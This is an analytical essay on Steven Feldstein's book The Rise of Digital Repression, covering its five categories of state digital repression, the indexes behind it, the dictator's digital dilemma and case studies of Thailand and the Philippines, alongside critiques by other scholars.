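# Steven Feldstein's The Rise of Digital Repression: Its Five Categories, Case Studies and Claims About AI

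## The book and its five categories of digital repression

*The Rise of Digital Repression: How Technology Is Reshaping Power, Politics, and Resistance* (2021) is a book by the American foreign-policy scholar Steven Feldstein about how governments use digital technology against people who challenge them. Feldstein is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, and directs its programme on democracy, conflict and governance. Under President Obama he was a deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's bureau for democracy, human rights and labour, responsible for Africa policy.

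He began to think about the subject in 2017, just after leaving that job. In the book's opening pages, which Princeton Alumni Weekly printed, he describes hearing about Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities were collecting DNA from the Uighur population, monitoring phone calls and messages, and watching public squares with facial recognition cameras. He wanted to know whether this was unique to China, and concluded that it was part of a wider trend.

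In the early 2010s, many experts spoke of "liberation technologies", tools that would let citizens organise against their rulers, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 seemed to prove them right. In *Steven Feldstein on Winning the Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order*, Feldstein (2022) recalls that governments then learned from the experience and turned the same tools on opposition movements and journalists. In the book's introduction, however, he warns against the impression that new technology has fully upended the balance between citizen and government.

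The book has eight chapters, according to the bookseller BookCurl: an introduction, one on governments' motives, one on global patterns, one each on Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia, one on artificial intelligence and big data, and one on possible responses. In December 2022, UofL News announced that Feldstein had won the University of Louisville's 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order, a $100,000 prize. Reviewing the book in *Perspectives on Politics*, Anita Gohdes (2022), a political scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, called it the most detailed account to date of the various aspects of digital repression and recommended it especially to newcomers for its wealth of examples.

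### What counts as digital repression

Feldstein defines digital repression as the use of information and communications technology to watch, coerce or manipulate individuals or groups to deter particular activities or beliefs that challenge the state. He repeats the definition in his E-International Relations *Interview*, and other scholars have adopted it.

The definition's opening words limit it to repression that uses information and communications technology. Spyware, website filters and networks of fake accounts qualify, but a neighbour who informs on a dissident to the police does not, unless a phone or platform is involved. The three verbs, "surveil", "coerce" and "manipulate", are broad enough that someone can suffer digital repression without feeling any force. A government that manipulates what people read or secretly logs whom they call meets the description, as does one that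 threatens them.

Whether a use of technology counts as digital repression depends mostly on its purpose, which is also the hardest part of the definition to check. A street camera that helps police catch car thieves is surveillance but not repression, while the same camera trained on an opposition rally may well be both. Feldstein runs into this difficulty when he writes about contact-tracing apps in the coronavirus pandemic, because nobody could tell from the app alone which kind of use it served. He grants that many governments had legitimate reasons for the apps, but notes that reports of privacy violations and human rights abuses were increasing.

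The challenge must also be to the state, which excludes a company harvesting data to sell advertising and an abusive husband tracking his wife's phone. The definition does not specify who does the repressing, but Feldstein limits the book to state-led repression. The definition also does not mention the type of regime. Ogden and Hagen (2023), in *Digital Repression*, a collection of essays on the subject, adopt his wording partly because this omission lets researchers study democracies alongside autocracies.

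Feldstein's definition adapts one that the political scientist Christian Davenport gave in 2007. Davenport defined repression as actual or threatened physical sanctions against a person or organisation, within the state's own territory, meant to impose a cost on the target and to deter activities or beliefs that officials see as a challenge. Feldstein's last clause is close to Davenport's, but he replaces physical sanctions with the use of technology, so his definition includes disinformation that imposes no cost on its audience. He also drops the territorial limit, so it includes the harassment of exiles abroad.

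### The five categories

Feldstein sorts techniques of digital repression into surveillance, censorship, social manipulation and disinformation, internet shutdowns, and the persecution of individuals for what they do online.

Surveillance is the monitoring of people's communications, movements or data. A government needs cameras, checkpoints, databases and many officials to watch a whole population, as in Xinjiang, but it may need little more than commercial software to watch one person. In April 2022 the Greek news outlet Inside Story reported that someone had targeted the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, with spyware called Predator. Ogden and Hagen explain that the operator sends a deceptive link and can then monitor everything on the infected phone. Greece's intelligence service had separately monitored Koukakis for part of 2020. The prime minister denied later accusations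 that the state had sanctioned spyware attacks on more than thirty people. Koukakis learned of the surveillance only in March 2022, so it can hardly have deterred him while it was going on. Secret monitoring affects dissent indirectly, because officials can use what they find to intimidate or discredit a critic, and others who hear of the case may become more cautious.

States censor by blocking, removing or restricting access to online content. This requires either filtering equipment on the networks or power over the companies that host the posts, and China has both. In *Understanding the Incentives Driving Digital Repression*, an essay written after the book, Feldstein (2023) describes the "great firewall" that filters content entering and leaving the country, and the bans on Google and Facebook. Censors want to keep critics from reaching an audience, including people who might join a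 protest if they knew about it.

Officials who use social manipulation and disinformation can leave a critic's post up and surround it with false stories, trolling and masses of pro-government messages. They need accounts and people or programs to run them, but no control over any network, so this form of repression is comparatively easy to take up. They hope that readers will stop knowing whom to believe, or that critics will tire of the abuse and fall silent. Feldstein's example in the 2023 essay is Brazil, where politicians including the then president, Jair Bolsonaro, turned to disinformation, and false claims on subjects from Covid to cannibalism spread around the 2022 election. The example fits awkwardly because the definition of digital repression requires deterrence, and a candidate who lies to win votes is not obviously deterring anyone from challenging the state.

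Internet shutdowns are cruder. The government cuts or slows internet access in a place for a time, which requires only authority over the companies that run the networks. Ogden and Hagen report 155 shutdowns in 29 countries in 2020. India carried out 109 of them, including one in Kashmir that lasted the whole year. Protesters lose a means of coordinating, and people elsewhere lose sight of what happens next, which can matter more. Gohdes recounts in *Do digital technologies benefit governments or empower civil society actors?* (Global Policy) that during mass protests in Iran in 2019, the authorities shut down the internet, used lethal force, and threatened victims' relatives to keep them from talking once the connection came back.

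The fifth category, persecution of online users, covers arrests, prosecutions and attacks on individuals for what they say or do online. The government relies on police, courts and prisons, and on laws broad enough to cover online posts. *Russia's Digital Repression Landscape* (Mahon and Walker, 2024) reports that prosecutions for online activity in Russia did not rise significantly between 2015 and 2019, but sentences grew harsher, with the number of prison sentences rising from 18 in 2015 to 38 in 2019. Over half the cases that came to trial concerned posts on VKontakte, a Russian counterpart of Facebook. Legislators also added "disrespect for power" to an article of the administrative code, and prosecutors cited it as the ground in 44 of the 78 cases they brought under that article in 2019.

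Thirty-eight prison terms are few in a country of more than 140 million people, so any deterrent effect has to come from the example they set. Mahon and Walker believe the example has worked and that Russians now keep their grievances to themselves, but sentencing figures can't establish that. Jennifer Earl, a sociologist who has reviewed nearly 200 studies of digital repression with two colleagues, says in Scientific American's *Russia Is Using 'Digital Repression' to Suppress Dissent* that in many cases such efforts backfire and produce more protest.

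### Techniques that fit two categories

Feldstein told E-International Relations that the techniques overlap in many circumstances, but that he separates them because each category relies on its own set of tools. The distinction is practical, since a government that filters websites needs different equipment and suppliers from one that runs a troll campaign. In a short review, Rød, a political scientist at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, singles out the categorisation for praise because it shows the different approaches a government can take while the repertoire keeps changing.

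Feldstein himself identifies flooding as an overlap between his categories. In an interview with the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), he describes it as drowning out legitimate critics with a mass of pro-government posts. Officials delete nothing, but few people see the criticism, so the result resembles censorship. The posts need not be false. Earl mentions research on China in which the flood included entertaining stories about local events and cheerleading for local government. Flooding fits under social manipulation by its tools, which are accounts and posters rather than filters, but under censorship by its effect on critics.

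Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, instead divide the field by purpose into manufacturing support for the incumbent, reducing the threat from existing opposition, and preventing future opposition. They place the spread of false information in the first category and observe that governments pair it with selective censorship. Their scheme therefore accommodates this pairing more easily than Feldstein's does. However, outsiders can often detect a filter or a network of fake accounts, but they can only guess what the officials behind it intended. One campaign may also serve all three purposes, so their categories overlap too.

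Nigeria's 2021 ban on Twitter is harder to classify. The book doesn't cover it, because the government imposed it in June, some weeks after publication. One could call the ban a shutdown, because the state cut off a communication service for the whole country regardless of what users were posting, or equally censorship, because only one source of content disappeared while the rest of the internet stayed up. Feldstein, talking to USIP, listed it as social media censorship. That is consistent with his treatment of China, whose bans on Google and Facebook he describes alongside the firewall.

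His emphasis on tools gives a reason for the choice, though he does not state it. A virtual private network (VPN) hides which sites a person is visiting, so it can often get around a block on one platform, but it cannot work without an internet connection. By that test, the Twitter ban was censorship and the blackout in Kashmir was a shutdown. Iran in 2022 is harder to classify, because the government responded to nationwide protests by shutting down the internet and also disrupting Instagram and WhatsApp. A researcher who counts platform bans as shutdowns will report more shutdowns and less censorship from the same events.

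### Where digital repression ends and the offline kind begins

Persecution raises a different problem, because it can include physical attacks that don't use information technology. On page 99 of the book, Feldstein mentions Anurak "Ford" Jeantawanicha, a Thai activist whom pro-government thugs beat with pipes for publishing Facebook posts about planned protests. Feldstein reprinted the page in *Steven Feldstein's "The Rise of Digital Repression"* (2021), a post for a blog that features page 99 of different books.

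The fifth category plainly covers this assault, since Anurak was attacked for something he did online. But the assault may not meet the book's definition of digital repression, which requires the use of technology to watch, coerce or manipulate, because the attackers used pipes. They may have chosen him after somebody read his Facebook posts, which could count as surveillance, but they could also have heard about the posts from a friend and beaten him in the same way. It is also unclear whether thugs who favour the government count as the state.

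The line looks even thinner in Feldstein's next sentence, which describes an attack on another activist, Sirawith "Ja New" Seritiwat. Four men with baseball bats put him in hospital on the evening before a planned pro-democracy rally. Feldstein doesn't mention an online post in that case. The two assaults look alike and apparently had the same aim, but only the first can clearly be called "digital" repression.

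Ildar Daminov, a doctoral researcher at Central European University in Vienna, reviewed *The Rise of Digital Repression* on Goodreads in March 2023. He asked how to classify the prosecution of online activists whom the state discovered by non-digital means. Since the outcome for the activist is the same, he doubted that digital repression is a separate phenomenon. He also wondered why anyone needs the new term, given that scholars already distinguish overt from covert repression and material from immaterial. He later repeated the argument about activists almost word for word in "When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?" (*Swiss Political Science Review*, 2024).

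The objection is a good one against the fifth category. It has less force against the other four, where the tools are digital and it doesn't matter how the police found the target. Daminov proposes "covert repression" instead, by which he means less visible, non-violent sanctions, or activities that support them, which make it harder to take part in politics. He says that this fits Feldstein's concept, but it's hard to see how, since the attack on Anurak was violent and a blackout across a whole region is highly visible. Some digital repression even depends on being seen. When reports came in 2022 of Moscow police stopping people to read the messages on their phones, Earl thought the point was less to gather information than to frighten everyone else. Daminov still uses Feldstein's data. His article compares 83 non-democratic regimes using the digital repression index, the book's country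 score.

*The Digital Repression of Social Movements, Protest, and Activism* (2022), by Earl, Thomas Maher and Jennifer Pan, deals with the boundary more directly. Under its definition, which Daminov quotes, repression is digital if it raises the cost of digital activism by any means, or if it uses digital tools to raise the cost of activism anywhere. The first part covers Anurak's beating and Daminov's example of an activist whom the police found without using a computer.

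Their typology separates physical control, which acts on people, from information control, which acts on what people can read and share. Each can work through coercion or through "channeling", their word for steering people towards preferred behaviour without force, and both methods can be overt or covert. They also classify repression by who carries it out, and they cover a wider range of actors than Feldstein, including private actors and those only loosely tied to the state. Under this typology, the assault on Anurak is overt physical coercion and flooding is information channeling. Nigeria's Twitter ban is no longer hard to classify, because platform blocks and shutdowns both count as overt information coercion. However, the typology no longer separates blocks from shutdowns, which differ in their tools and in what a citizen can do about them.

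Earl, Maher and Pan's scheme also has unclear boundaries between its categories. Daminov finds it unconvincing that they list online platforms' community standards as physical control. Mahon and Walker, applying the scheme to Russia, classify the country's electronic draft notices as covert channeling, the category for discreet steering without force. But a Russian who ignores such a notice may lose the right to drive, sell property or leave the country, which seems much closer to coercion and not very covert.

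A small change to Feldstein's definition would fix most of this problem. If it covered coercion in response to what people do online, as well as coercion that uses technology, it would match his own fifth category. Anurak's beating would then count as digital repression and Ja New's would not, because on the facts Feldstein gives, only Anurak was beaten for what he did online. Daminov could still ask how classifying the two beatings differently helps someone studying repression.

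## Why governments choose different techniques

Feldstein compares countries using two numerical indexes and finds that digital repression correlates with autocracy and with older kinds of repression. He also argues that rulers choose techniques according to how much each would harm their own interests, a problem he calls the dictator's digital dilemma.

### How the indexes are built

The data come from the Digital Society Project, which surveys experts about online politics in countries they know well. Usually at least five experts rate each practice for each country and year, according to the *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026). A statistical model that allows for disagreement and error combines the ratings into a score, typically between −5 and 5. Zero is roughly the average across all countries and years, so a score of zero indicates a typical level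 of repression rather than none.

Feldstein merged eight of these scores into his digital repression index. He used factor analysis, which looks for a single underlying quantity that would explain why several measures tend to rise and fall together. Feldstein (2026), in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, lists the eight components, which fit his five categories roughly like this:

| Category | Components of the index |
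|---|---|
| Surveillance | Government monitoring of social media |
| Censorship | Internet filtering; social media censorship |
| Social manipulation and disinformation | False information spread at home by the government; the same by political parties |
| Internet shutdowns | Shutdowns of the internet; shutdowns of social media |
| Persecution of online users | Arrests for political content |

Some of the index's components match the book's categories only loosely. The one surveillance component covers only social media, so spyware on a journalist's phone or facial recognition in the streets need not raise a country's score. A separate index in the book covers AI and big-data surveillance in 179 countries. A beating like Anurak's does not count as an arrest. False information from political parties does count, although Feldstein limits the book to repression by the state.

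The companion capacity index combines scores for four government abilities: filtering the internet, shutting it down, regulating online content and maintaining cyber security. Governments can use most of these abilities for ordinary purposes. The index does not measure how well trained or disciplined the security forces are, although Feldstein told USIP that digital techniques have less effect in countries such as Bangladesh and Uganda, which lack disciplined forces.

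Feldstein posted the first versions of the index in December 2020, a few months before the book appeared. *Digital Repression Index 2010-19* (Feldstein, 2020) covered ten years, and the current release covers 2004 to 2024. The calculation has also changed. *2019 Digital Repression Index* (Feldstein, 2020) adjusted three components for the share of people who use social media, presumably because monitoring Facebook matters less where few people use it. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (Feldstein, 2022) adjusted five. Feldstein's description of the current release mentions no such adjustment.

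Reviewing the book in *The Information Society*, Reyhan Topal praised Feldstein for introducing the indexes and called them a "noteworthy methodological contribution". The indexes do seem useful, since other researchers have taken up the data, but the idea was less new than Topal suggests. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright had already built a repression index and a capacity index from the same survey in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (March 2020). Their capacity index has the same four components as Feldstein's current one, and their repression index shares five of his eight. Their repression index also includes government-controlled alternatives to social media and leaves out disinformation and arrests.

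### Autocracies and democracies

Autocracies use digital repression far more than democracies do. In *Measuring Digital Repression*, the slides for a 2023 talk, Feldstein (2023) listed North Korea, Turkmenistan, Eritrea, South Sudan, Iran and China as the highest scorers for 2022, and Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Lithuania and Finland as the lowest. South and Central Asia had the highest regional average, at 0.94, and Europe and Eurasia the lowest, at −0.74.

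China's sixth place in the index is odd, because Feldstein wrote in his essay for Ogden and Hagen's collection, published the same year, that no other authoritarian regime had attained China's level of digital repression. He was probably thinking of sophistication, which the index doesn't measure. The experts rate what a government does, and a government can block or shut down a great deal with crude equipment. South Sudan's place above China is therefore little evidence of which country has the more capable system.

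Democracies, especially weak ones, also use digital repression, but Feldstein told USIP that they generally favour disinformation over mass surveillance or widespread filtering. He argues that blocking websites in Brazil would provoke a public backlash because the country has an established tradition of protecting free expression.

In Ogden and Hagen's collection, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor report that democracies in 2019 relied most on monitoring social media, followed by censoring it. Their findings may differ from Feldstein's because the index they built with Wright doesn't include disinformation. Feldstein's index does, but it also counts false claims by political parties, some of which may be only dishonest campaigning.

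Researchers also disagree about which governments have more capacity for digital repression. According to Daminov, Feldstein found that democracies have much more than autocracies, while Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships have slightly more. Both accounts may be consistent with the weaker claim that democracies use less digital repression than their capacity would predict and dictatorships use more. Frantz and colleagues give Eritrea and Tajikistan as examples of such dictatorships, and suggest that these governments rely on basic techniques like internet shutdowns. Low capacity therefore affects a government's choice of techniques more than it affects whether the government represses at all.

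### Whether political repression is the cause

Feldstein names existing political repression as the main driver of digital repression. He told USIP that curtailing political civil liberties, for instance by banning parties or preventing groups from organising, is "causally related" to the use of digital techniques. On his 2023 slides, however, he described the most influential factors only as "linked" to digital repression.

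Feldstein's statistical evidence, pooled from many countries over several years, shows correlations but doesn't establish their causes. A coup attempt, for example, may lead a ruler to both ban parties and block websites. Digital repression may also lead to other kinds of repression. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships with more digital repression use more torture and imprisonment, and the researchers treat digital repression as the cause.

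Part of the correlation may come from measuring the same thing twice. Feldstein counts censoring political speech as a restriction of political liberties, and his digital index includes online censorship and arrests for political content. A government that starts jailing bloggers could therefore score higher on both measures.

Timing is another difficulty, because experts give one score for a whole year. In Tunisia, protesters overthrew President Ben Ali in January 2011 and digital repression then fell sharply, so the experts' scores dropped from 2010 to 2011. Comparing protest and repression within 2011 would show many protests and little repression, which might suggest that the lack of repression had allowed the protests. Frantz and colleagues avoid this by using the previous year's repression score. They also look at changes within each dictatorship, which controls for lasting differences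 between countries.

The phrase "pre-existing political repression" on Feldstein's slides suggests that he also thinks political repression comes before digital repression. Even if it does, both could have a common cause, such as a growing opposition movement that a government first answers with arrests and later with website blocks.

The causal explanation is still plausible. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor suggest that governments find digital repression more attractive when they expect little public criticism or collective action in response. A government that has already restricted civil liberties can expect little of either. Daminov reports that the book's case studies also point to a country's history of repression and the scale of its digitalisation. However, he complains that Feldstein doesn't examine the institutions behind digital repression or build a theory from his findings. Without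 a tested account of how earlier repression leads to digital repression, "strong predictor" would be a safer description than "cause".

### The rise between 2021 and 2025

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), the introduction to a collection of Carnegie essays, reports that the mean digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. The essay reports increases in highly repressive states such as Russia and Myanmar, and also in the United States, Argentina and Italy, which have historically scored low.

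These figures probably come from a later version of the book's index. Feldstein and Joshi don't name the index, but the concept is the same and Feldstein worked on both. The book's own figures end in 2019, so these must be newer. They also run a year past the release that Feldstein posted in January 2026. He has changed his method between releases, so the comparison is sound only if he calculated both years in the same way.

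The increase from 86 to 91 countries is weak evidence that repression rose. It would show more countries becoming repressive only if the threshold had stayed fixed, but Feldstein and Joshi appear to compare each country's score with that year's mean. A country can therefore cross the threshold without changing. Suppose four countries score 0, 2, 2 and 8. Their mean is 3, and one country is above it. If the highest score falls to 3, the mean falls to 1.75 and three countries are above it, although repression has declined. If every country got worse by the same amount, the count would stay the same.

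The rise in the mean is better evidence if both years use the same scale, but it is small: 0.04, or about a fortieth of the distance between the highest and lowest regional averages on Feldstein's 2023 slides. Mechkova and colleagues warn that estimates can shift slightly between releases as experts join and leave, and they advise users to consider the uncertainty around each score. Feldstein and Joshi give no margin of error for the means. They say that AI is undoubtedly a big factor in the increase, but no component of the published index measures whether a government used AI.

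Even an exact average of the experts' ratings could mislead, because experts can only rate the repression they know about. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, use a mathematical model to show that when repression becomes easier to hide, a government may repress more while observers see less. The reverse can also happen if observers get better at detecting it. In their analysis of Russia from 2020 to 2025, visible repression rose, as it did in other expert measures, but their estimate of total repression stayed near its maximum throughout. Arrests are also a flawed measure, because a government that has frightened everyone into silence has few people left to arrest.

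A separate source supports the direction of the trend. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and internet freedom, found that global internet freedom declined for the sixteenth consecutive year between June 2025 and May 2026. Freedom House's scores also rely on expert judgement, so concealment could affect them.

### The dictator's digital dilemma

A single score shows how much a government represses, but not why it blocks websites instead of flooding them with propaganda. Feldstein explains that choice by looking at the downsides of the techniques. He sets out the problem in *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, an excerpt from his book that appeared on the Council on Foreign Relations' site.

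Rulers want a connected society because it brings economic growth and lets them find out what the public thinks. But the same connections help critics reach an audience and organise protests. If a ruler cuts these connections, businesses lose money, investors may leave, and people who had no quarrel with the government may turn against it. The dilemma for rulers is how to keep the benefits of connection without losing political control.

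China has come closest to giving its citizens the benefits of the internet while keeping control over it. When Google and other companies resisted mass censorship, the authorities nurtured national alternatives, such as Baidu and WeChat, that would follow their rules. Chinese citizens got a parallel internet with search, shopping and chat. The Communist Party also allows a good deal of discussion of the country's problems, so citizens can vent their grievances, and officials can respond to some of them and watch for trouble. The researcher Rebecca MacKinnon calls this approach "networked authoritarianism". Few governments can copy China because they lack its huge market and advanced technology sector.

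Other governments restrict access selectively. In Cameroon, President Paul Biya shut down the internet in the restive anglophone region but left it on elsewhere to avoid hurting his supporters. Ethiopia has used state ownership of telecoms to limit access when politically necessary. Thailand blocks websites but avoids shutdowns, which would threaten its economy and risk alienating the middle class.

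To avoid scaring off investors, a government can also leave the internet fairly open and rely on trolling and flooding instead, but some people will still hear its critics.

This account explains differences between techniques better than differences in the overall amount of repression. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found no link between wealth and the use of digital repression in dictatorships. If economic costs restrained rulers in general, richer dictatorships would probably repress less, since they usually have more digital business to lose. Feldstein could reply that rich dictatorships replace shutdowns with surveillance, so their total repression stays the same. This would fit his argument, but testing it would require comparing each component of digital repression separately in countries with large and small digital economies.

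### An older dilemma with almost the same name

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues examine a different problem in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024; published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2026). Repression makes people afraid to say what they think, so the ruler no longer knows how unpopular he is. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this problem in 1998.

In their model, a popular ruler always receives public signs of support. An unpopular ruler receives them with probability *q*, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend to support him. If *p* is the initial chance that the ruler is popular, then after seeing signs of support, everyone should raise that chance to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). If *p* is 40% and repression is light, with *q* at 0.1, public support raises the estimate to 87%. Under heavy repression, with *q* at 0.9, it raises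 the estimate only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

The ruler must then decide whether to mobilise his security forces, which takes resources and may be unnecessary, or do nothing and risk being overthrown. Mobilising takes fewer resources when repression is high, so a very repressive ruler mobilises. In a mildly repressive regime, the signs of support are believable enough to deter the opposition, and the dilemma disappears. The dilemma can be worst at levels of repression between these two, where a ruler may gamble on false support, as Nicolae Ceaușescu did in Romania in 1989.

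None of this tests Feldstein's version of the dictator's dilemma, because the model contains no internet and no economy that a crackdown might damage. It is relevant to one of the benefits he lists, information about public sentiment. He writes that digital technology has made the dilemma worse, which may be true of the conflict between growth and control. Frantz and colleagues argue that it has eased Wintrobe's problem, because a government that monitors social media can find discontent that people hide in public. The model doesn't cover that possibility either, because its ruler and opposition see the same signal, while a ruler who secretly reads citizens' messages would know more than his opponents.

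### Why protest movements sometimes win

Online protest movements have prevailed in Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia despite governments' advantages. Feldstein argues that this is because most digital repression techniques, apart from shutdowns, are meant to establish control over information and communications networks gradually. Governments make mistakes, and once a protest has started, news of it spreads online faster than officials can contain it. With luck and momentum, protesters can then defeat a strategy that had worked for years. He still thinks overall trends favour governments.

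Frantz and colleagues' results fit this view. They found that dictatorships with more digital repression face a lower risk of protest in the following year. Their example is Cambodia, where thousands protested against a fraudulent election in July 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook that August and shut down internet cafés in one province in December, yet anti-government protests peaked at 36 in 2014. Late that year, the government created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and in 2015 it gained more power over telecoms companies. By 2017, the number of protests had fallen to one. The early measures evidently did not stop the movement, which is consistent with Feldstein's distinction between short and long term. But the government also used brute force, so it is unclear from this case how much digital repression contributed to the decline.

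### Raising the cost of repression

The book's remedies are based on the idea that if rulers weigh the drawbacks of repression, their opponents can try to increase them. Feldstein proposes that civil society groups put reputational, economic, political and supply-side pressure on repressive governments. For example, a government that depends on foreign investment has reason to worry if an internet shutdown makes the country look like a bad place to do business.

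Feldstein also wants democracies to set clearer standards for how technology companies should behave, so that a company facing a demand to censor or hand over data could point to a common standard instead of resisting alone. He says democracies and civil society should also counter the spread of repressive equipment and services from authoritarian states such as China and Russia. Rød found the suggestions numerous and well informed.

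The remedies suit some countries better than others. Feldstein admits that large repressive states are less susceptible to such pressure, and his account of the dilemma explains why. A threat by foreign platforms to leave means little to China, which has replaced them. At the other extreme, Eritrea and North Korea have few digital businesses or foreign investors to lose. The pressure should work best on governments in the middle, such as Thailand's, which already avoid some techniques because of the cost. Even there, a government may only switch from a conspicuous technique to a less visible one.

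Feldstein gives a further reason to doubt supply-side pressure in his 2023 essay, where he argues that export controls on their own will do little because it is nearly impossible to stop general-purpose technology from spreading once companies sell it commercially. If political repression at home is the main driver, a government that loses one supplier will also look for another. Daminov, by contrast, takes the need to control exports from advanced democracies as the main policy message of the book's final part.

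That makes Chinese firms important, and a reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* criticized the book for saying too little about them. Feldstein has a partial answer, since companies in Europe, Israel and the United States sell far more spyware than Chinese firms do. But he also found that officials buy Chinese technology mainly because it is cheap. Standards that bind only Western companies could therefore send more customers to Chinese firms, which have less to fear from Western public opinion.

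## Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia

Feldstein studied how officials in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia choose techniques of digital repression and how their opponents respond. He also looked for evidence on whether China is responsible for the spread of digital repression.

### How Feldstein chose and studied the countries

The case studies took months to prepare and drew on several years of desk research. Feldstein visited Thailand first. In his post about page 99 of the book, he recalls that he didn't know whether anyone there would answer his questions, so he planned a trip to the Philippines as a back-up. In Bangkok he got most of the meetings he wanted, including some with senior policymakers and intelligence officials. They talked at length about why the state uses digital tools against perceived threats, and about its sensitive relationship with China. The Philippine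 trip also went well, and he included both countries in the book. His *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2020), given to a body that advises Congress, describes a third visit, to Addis Ababa in February 2020.

Feldstein doesn't seem to have picked the countries as a controlled comparison. To test whether domestic politics matters more than Chinese technology, a researcher would want countries with similar politics and different suppliers, or the reverse. Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia differ in both, and in wealth. His visits did give him officials' own explanations of what they were doing, which are valuable, but officials have reasons to make their government sound moderate and independent.

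### Thailand

Feldstein describes the Thai government as both lenient and harsh. Most Thais can read a wide variety of information, especially compared with people under similar regimes nearby. The government blocks some websites, mostly ones about the monarchy, gambling or pornography, and it monitors what people post, particularly influencers. Otherwise it generally leaves most citizens alone. Activists and officials kept telling him "we are not China".

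The regime treats people it sees as a threat very differently. One was the activist beaten over his Facebook posts. Gunmen in Cambodia abducted Wanchalearm "Tar" Satsaksit, a fierce critic of the military and monarchy. Three more activists vanished on a trip to Vietnam, and someone attacked the academic Pavin Chachavalpongpun with a chemical spray at his home in Japan. Feldstein lists these cases as examples of the regime's increasingly hardline tactics, although he says that nobody identified the gunmen. The government also occasionally punishes an ordinary citizen to deter others.

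Thai law gives officials wide discretion over whom to prosecute. Insulting the monarchy (lèse-majesté) was already a crime under Article 112 of the Criminal Code, and since 2017 the government has added provisions against actions that violate public morals or threaten national security or public order. Agents used to enforce censorship informally, by knocking on people's doors, and Feldstein sees the new laws as a move to formal legal repression. Such laws can be applied broadly. In April 2025, the authorities charged Paul Chambers, an American academic, with royal defamation and a computer crime over a promotional blurb for a seminar in Singapore. They later dropped the charges, but by then he had left his university post and fled the country, according to the news site Prachatai English.

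Royalist volunteer groups in Thailand, such as Social Sanction and the Rubbish Collection Organization, report alleged offenders to the police and post their profiles on Facebook so that others can bully them. Their targets include opposition politicians, scholars and journalists. The government has also reportedly trained more than 100,000 students as "cyber scouts", partly to monitor other people.

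Later figures suggest that these volunteers matter a great deal. An article in the Kyoto Review counts 239 lèse-majesté cases between November 2020 and November 2022, and says that ordinary citizens, including members of royalist groups, filed 109 of the complaints. Some royalists deliberately file at a police station far from the accused person's home, so that the travel itself becomes a punishment. Relying on volunteers saves the state effort, but it also means the government doesn't fully control whom the police investigate, which is a problem if it wants to leave most people alone.

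Thailand has avoided internet shutdowns, which Feldstein attributes to the dictator's digital dilemma. He told E-International Relations that many autocrats have a bargain with their country's elites, who accept political control in return for growth or for being left to run their businesses. The Thai government will therefore avoid a technique if business leaders think it would jeopardise outside investment.

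An earlier episode suggests that ordinary users can restrain the government too. The junta that seized power in 2014 planned a "Single Gateway" to route Thailand's international internet traffic through one point under state control. Opponents campaigned against it, hackers reportedly broke into government websites, and the junta dropped the plan in October 2015. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the junta instead proposed amending the Computer Crime Act the following April, presenting the change as a way to help the digital economy. Prosecutors can use a criminal law against a few people at a time, whereas the gateway would have affected everyone who went online.

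The pattern has continued in Thailand. The authorities charged at least 208 people, 14 of them children, over political expression between March 2022 and March 2026, according to *Universal Periodic Review (UPR)* (2026) by the human rights federation FIDH and Thai groups. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of at least 1,986 people since the 2014 coup, including 284 accused of lèse-majesté.

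These numbers are small compared with the audience for criticism. IBTimes UK's *Thai Man Jailed 18 Months Over Facebook Comment Criticising Monarchy* concerns a comment in Royalist Marketplace, a private Facebook group that Pavin founded and that now has more than 2.2 million members. Even if all 284 lèse-majesté defendants had belonged to the group, they would be only about one in 7,700 of its members. That fits Feldstein's description well. However, eighteen months in prison for one comment suggests that ordinary users can't be sure the state will leave them alone.

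### The Philippines

The government of Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, relied instead on spreading false propaganda and using social media to harass and intimidate its critics, mainly on Facebook. Feldstein told USIP that Duterte had staked his rule on his ability to "systematically distort online information". These methods suited an elected president in a country where people are used to an open internet.

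Chinese companies were also working with Duterte's government to install "safe city" surveillance in Manila: networks of cameras and other sensors for the police. The project got wide media coverage, but Feldstein considers it "really a side activity", because the regime relied mainly on disinformation, most of which spread on Facebook, an American platform. He asks whether Facebook or the Chinese surveillance firms did more to abet Duterte's repression, and leaves the question open.

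The comparison is a little unfair to Facebook, which ran a service that anyone could use and didn't build a tool to a government's order. But it's a good argument against measuring foreign influence by counting Chinese cameras. A camera network can be expensive and much discussed but contribute little to repression. It can also outlast the government that bought it, so surveillance that was marginal under Duterte could matter more under a later president.

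Feldstein calls the disinformation strategy unique to the Philippines and ties it closely to Duterte, but it has outlived his presidency. Freedom House's *Philippines* describes how false claims proliferated before the May 2022 election, in which Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the son of the late dictator, won the presidency and Duterte's daughter Sara won the vice-presidency. The International Criminal Court has since had the elder Duterte arrested over his drug war. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still lists organised disinformation campaigns among the things that undermine fair competition in Philippine elections. "Red-tagging", or accusing critics of being communists, has also persisted, although violence and impunity have decreased somewhat since 2022.

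This supports Feldstein's view that the causes are domestic, but it makes Duterte himself look less important.

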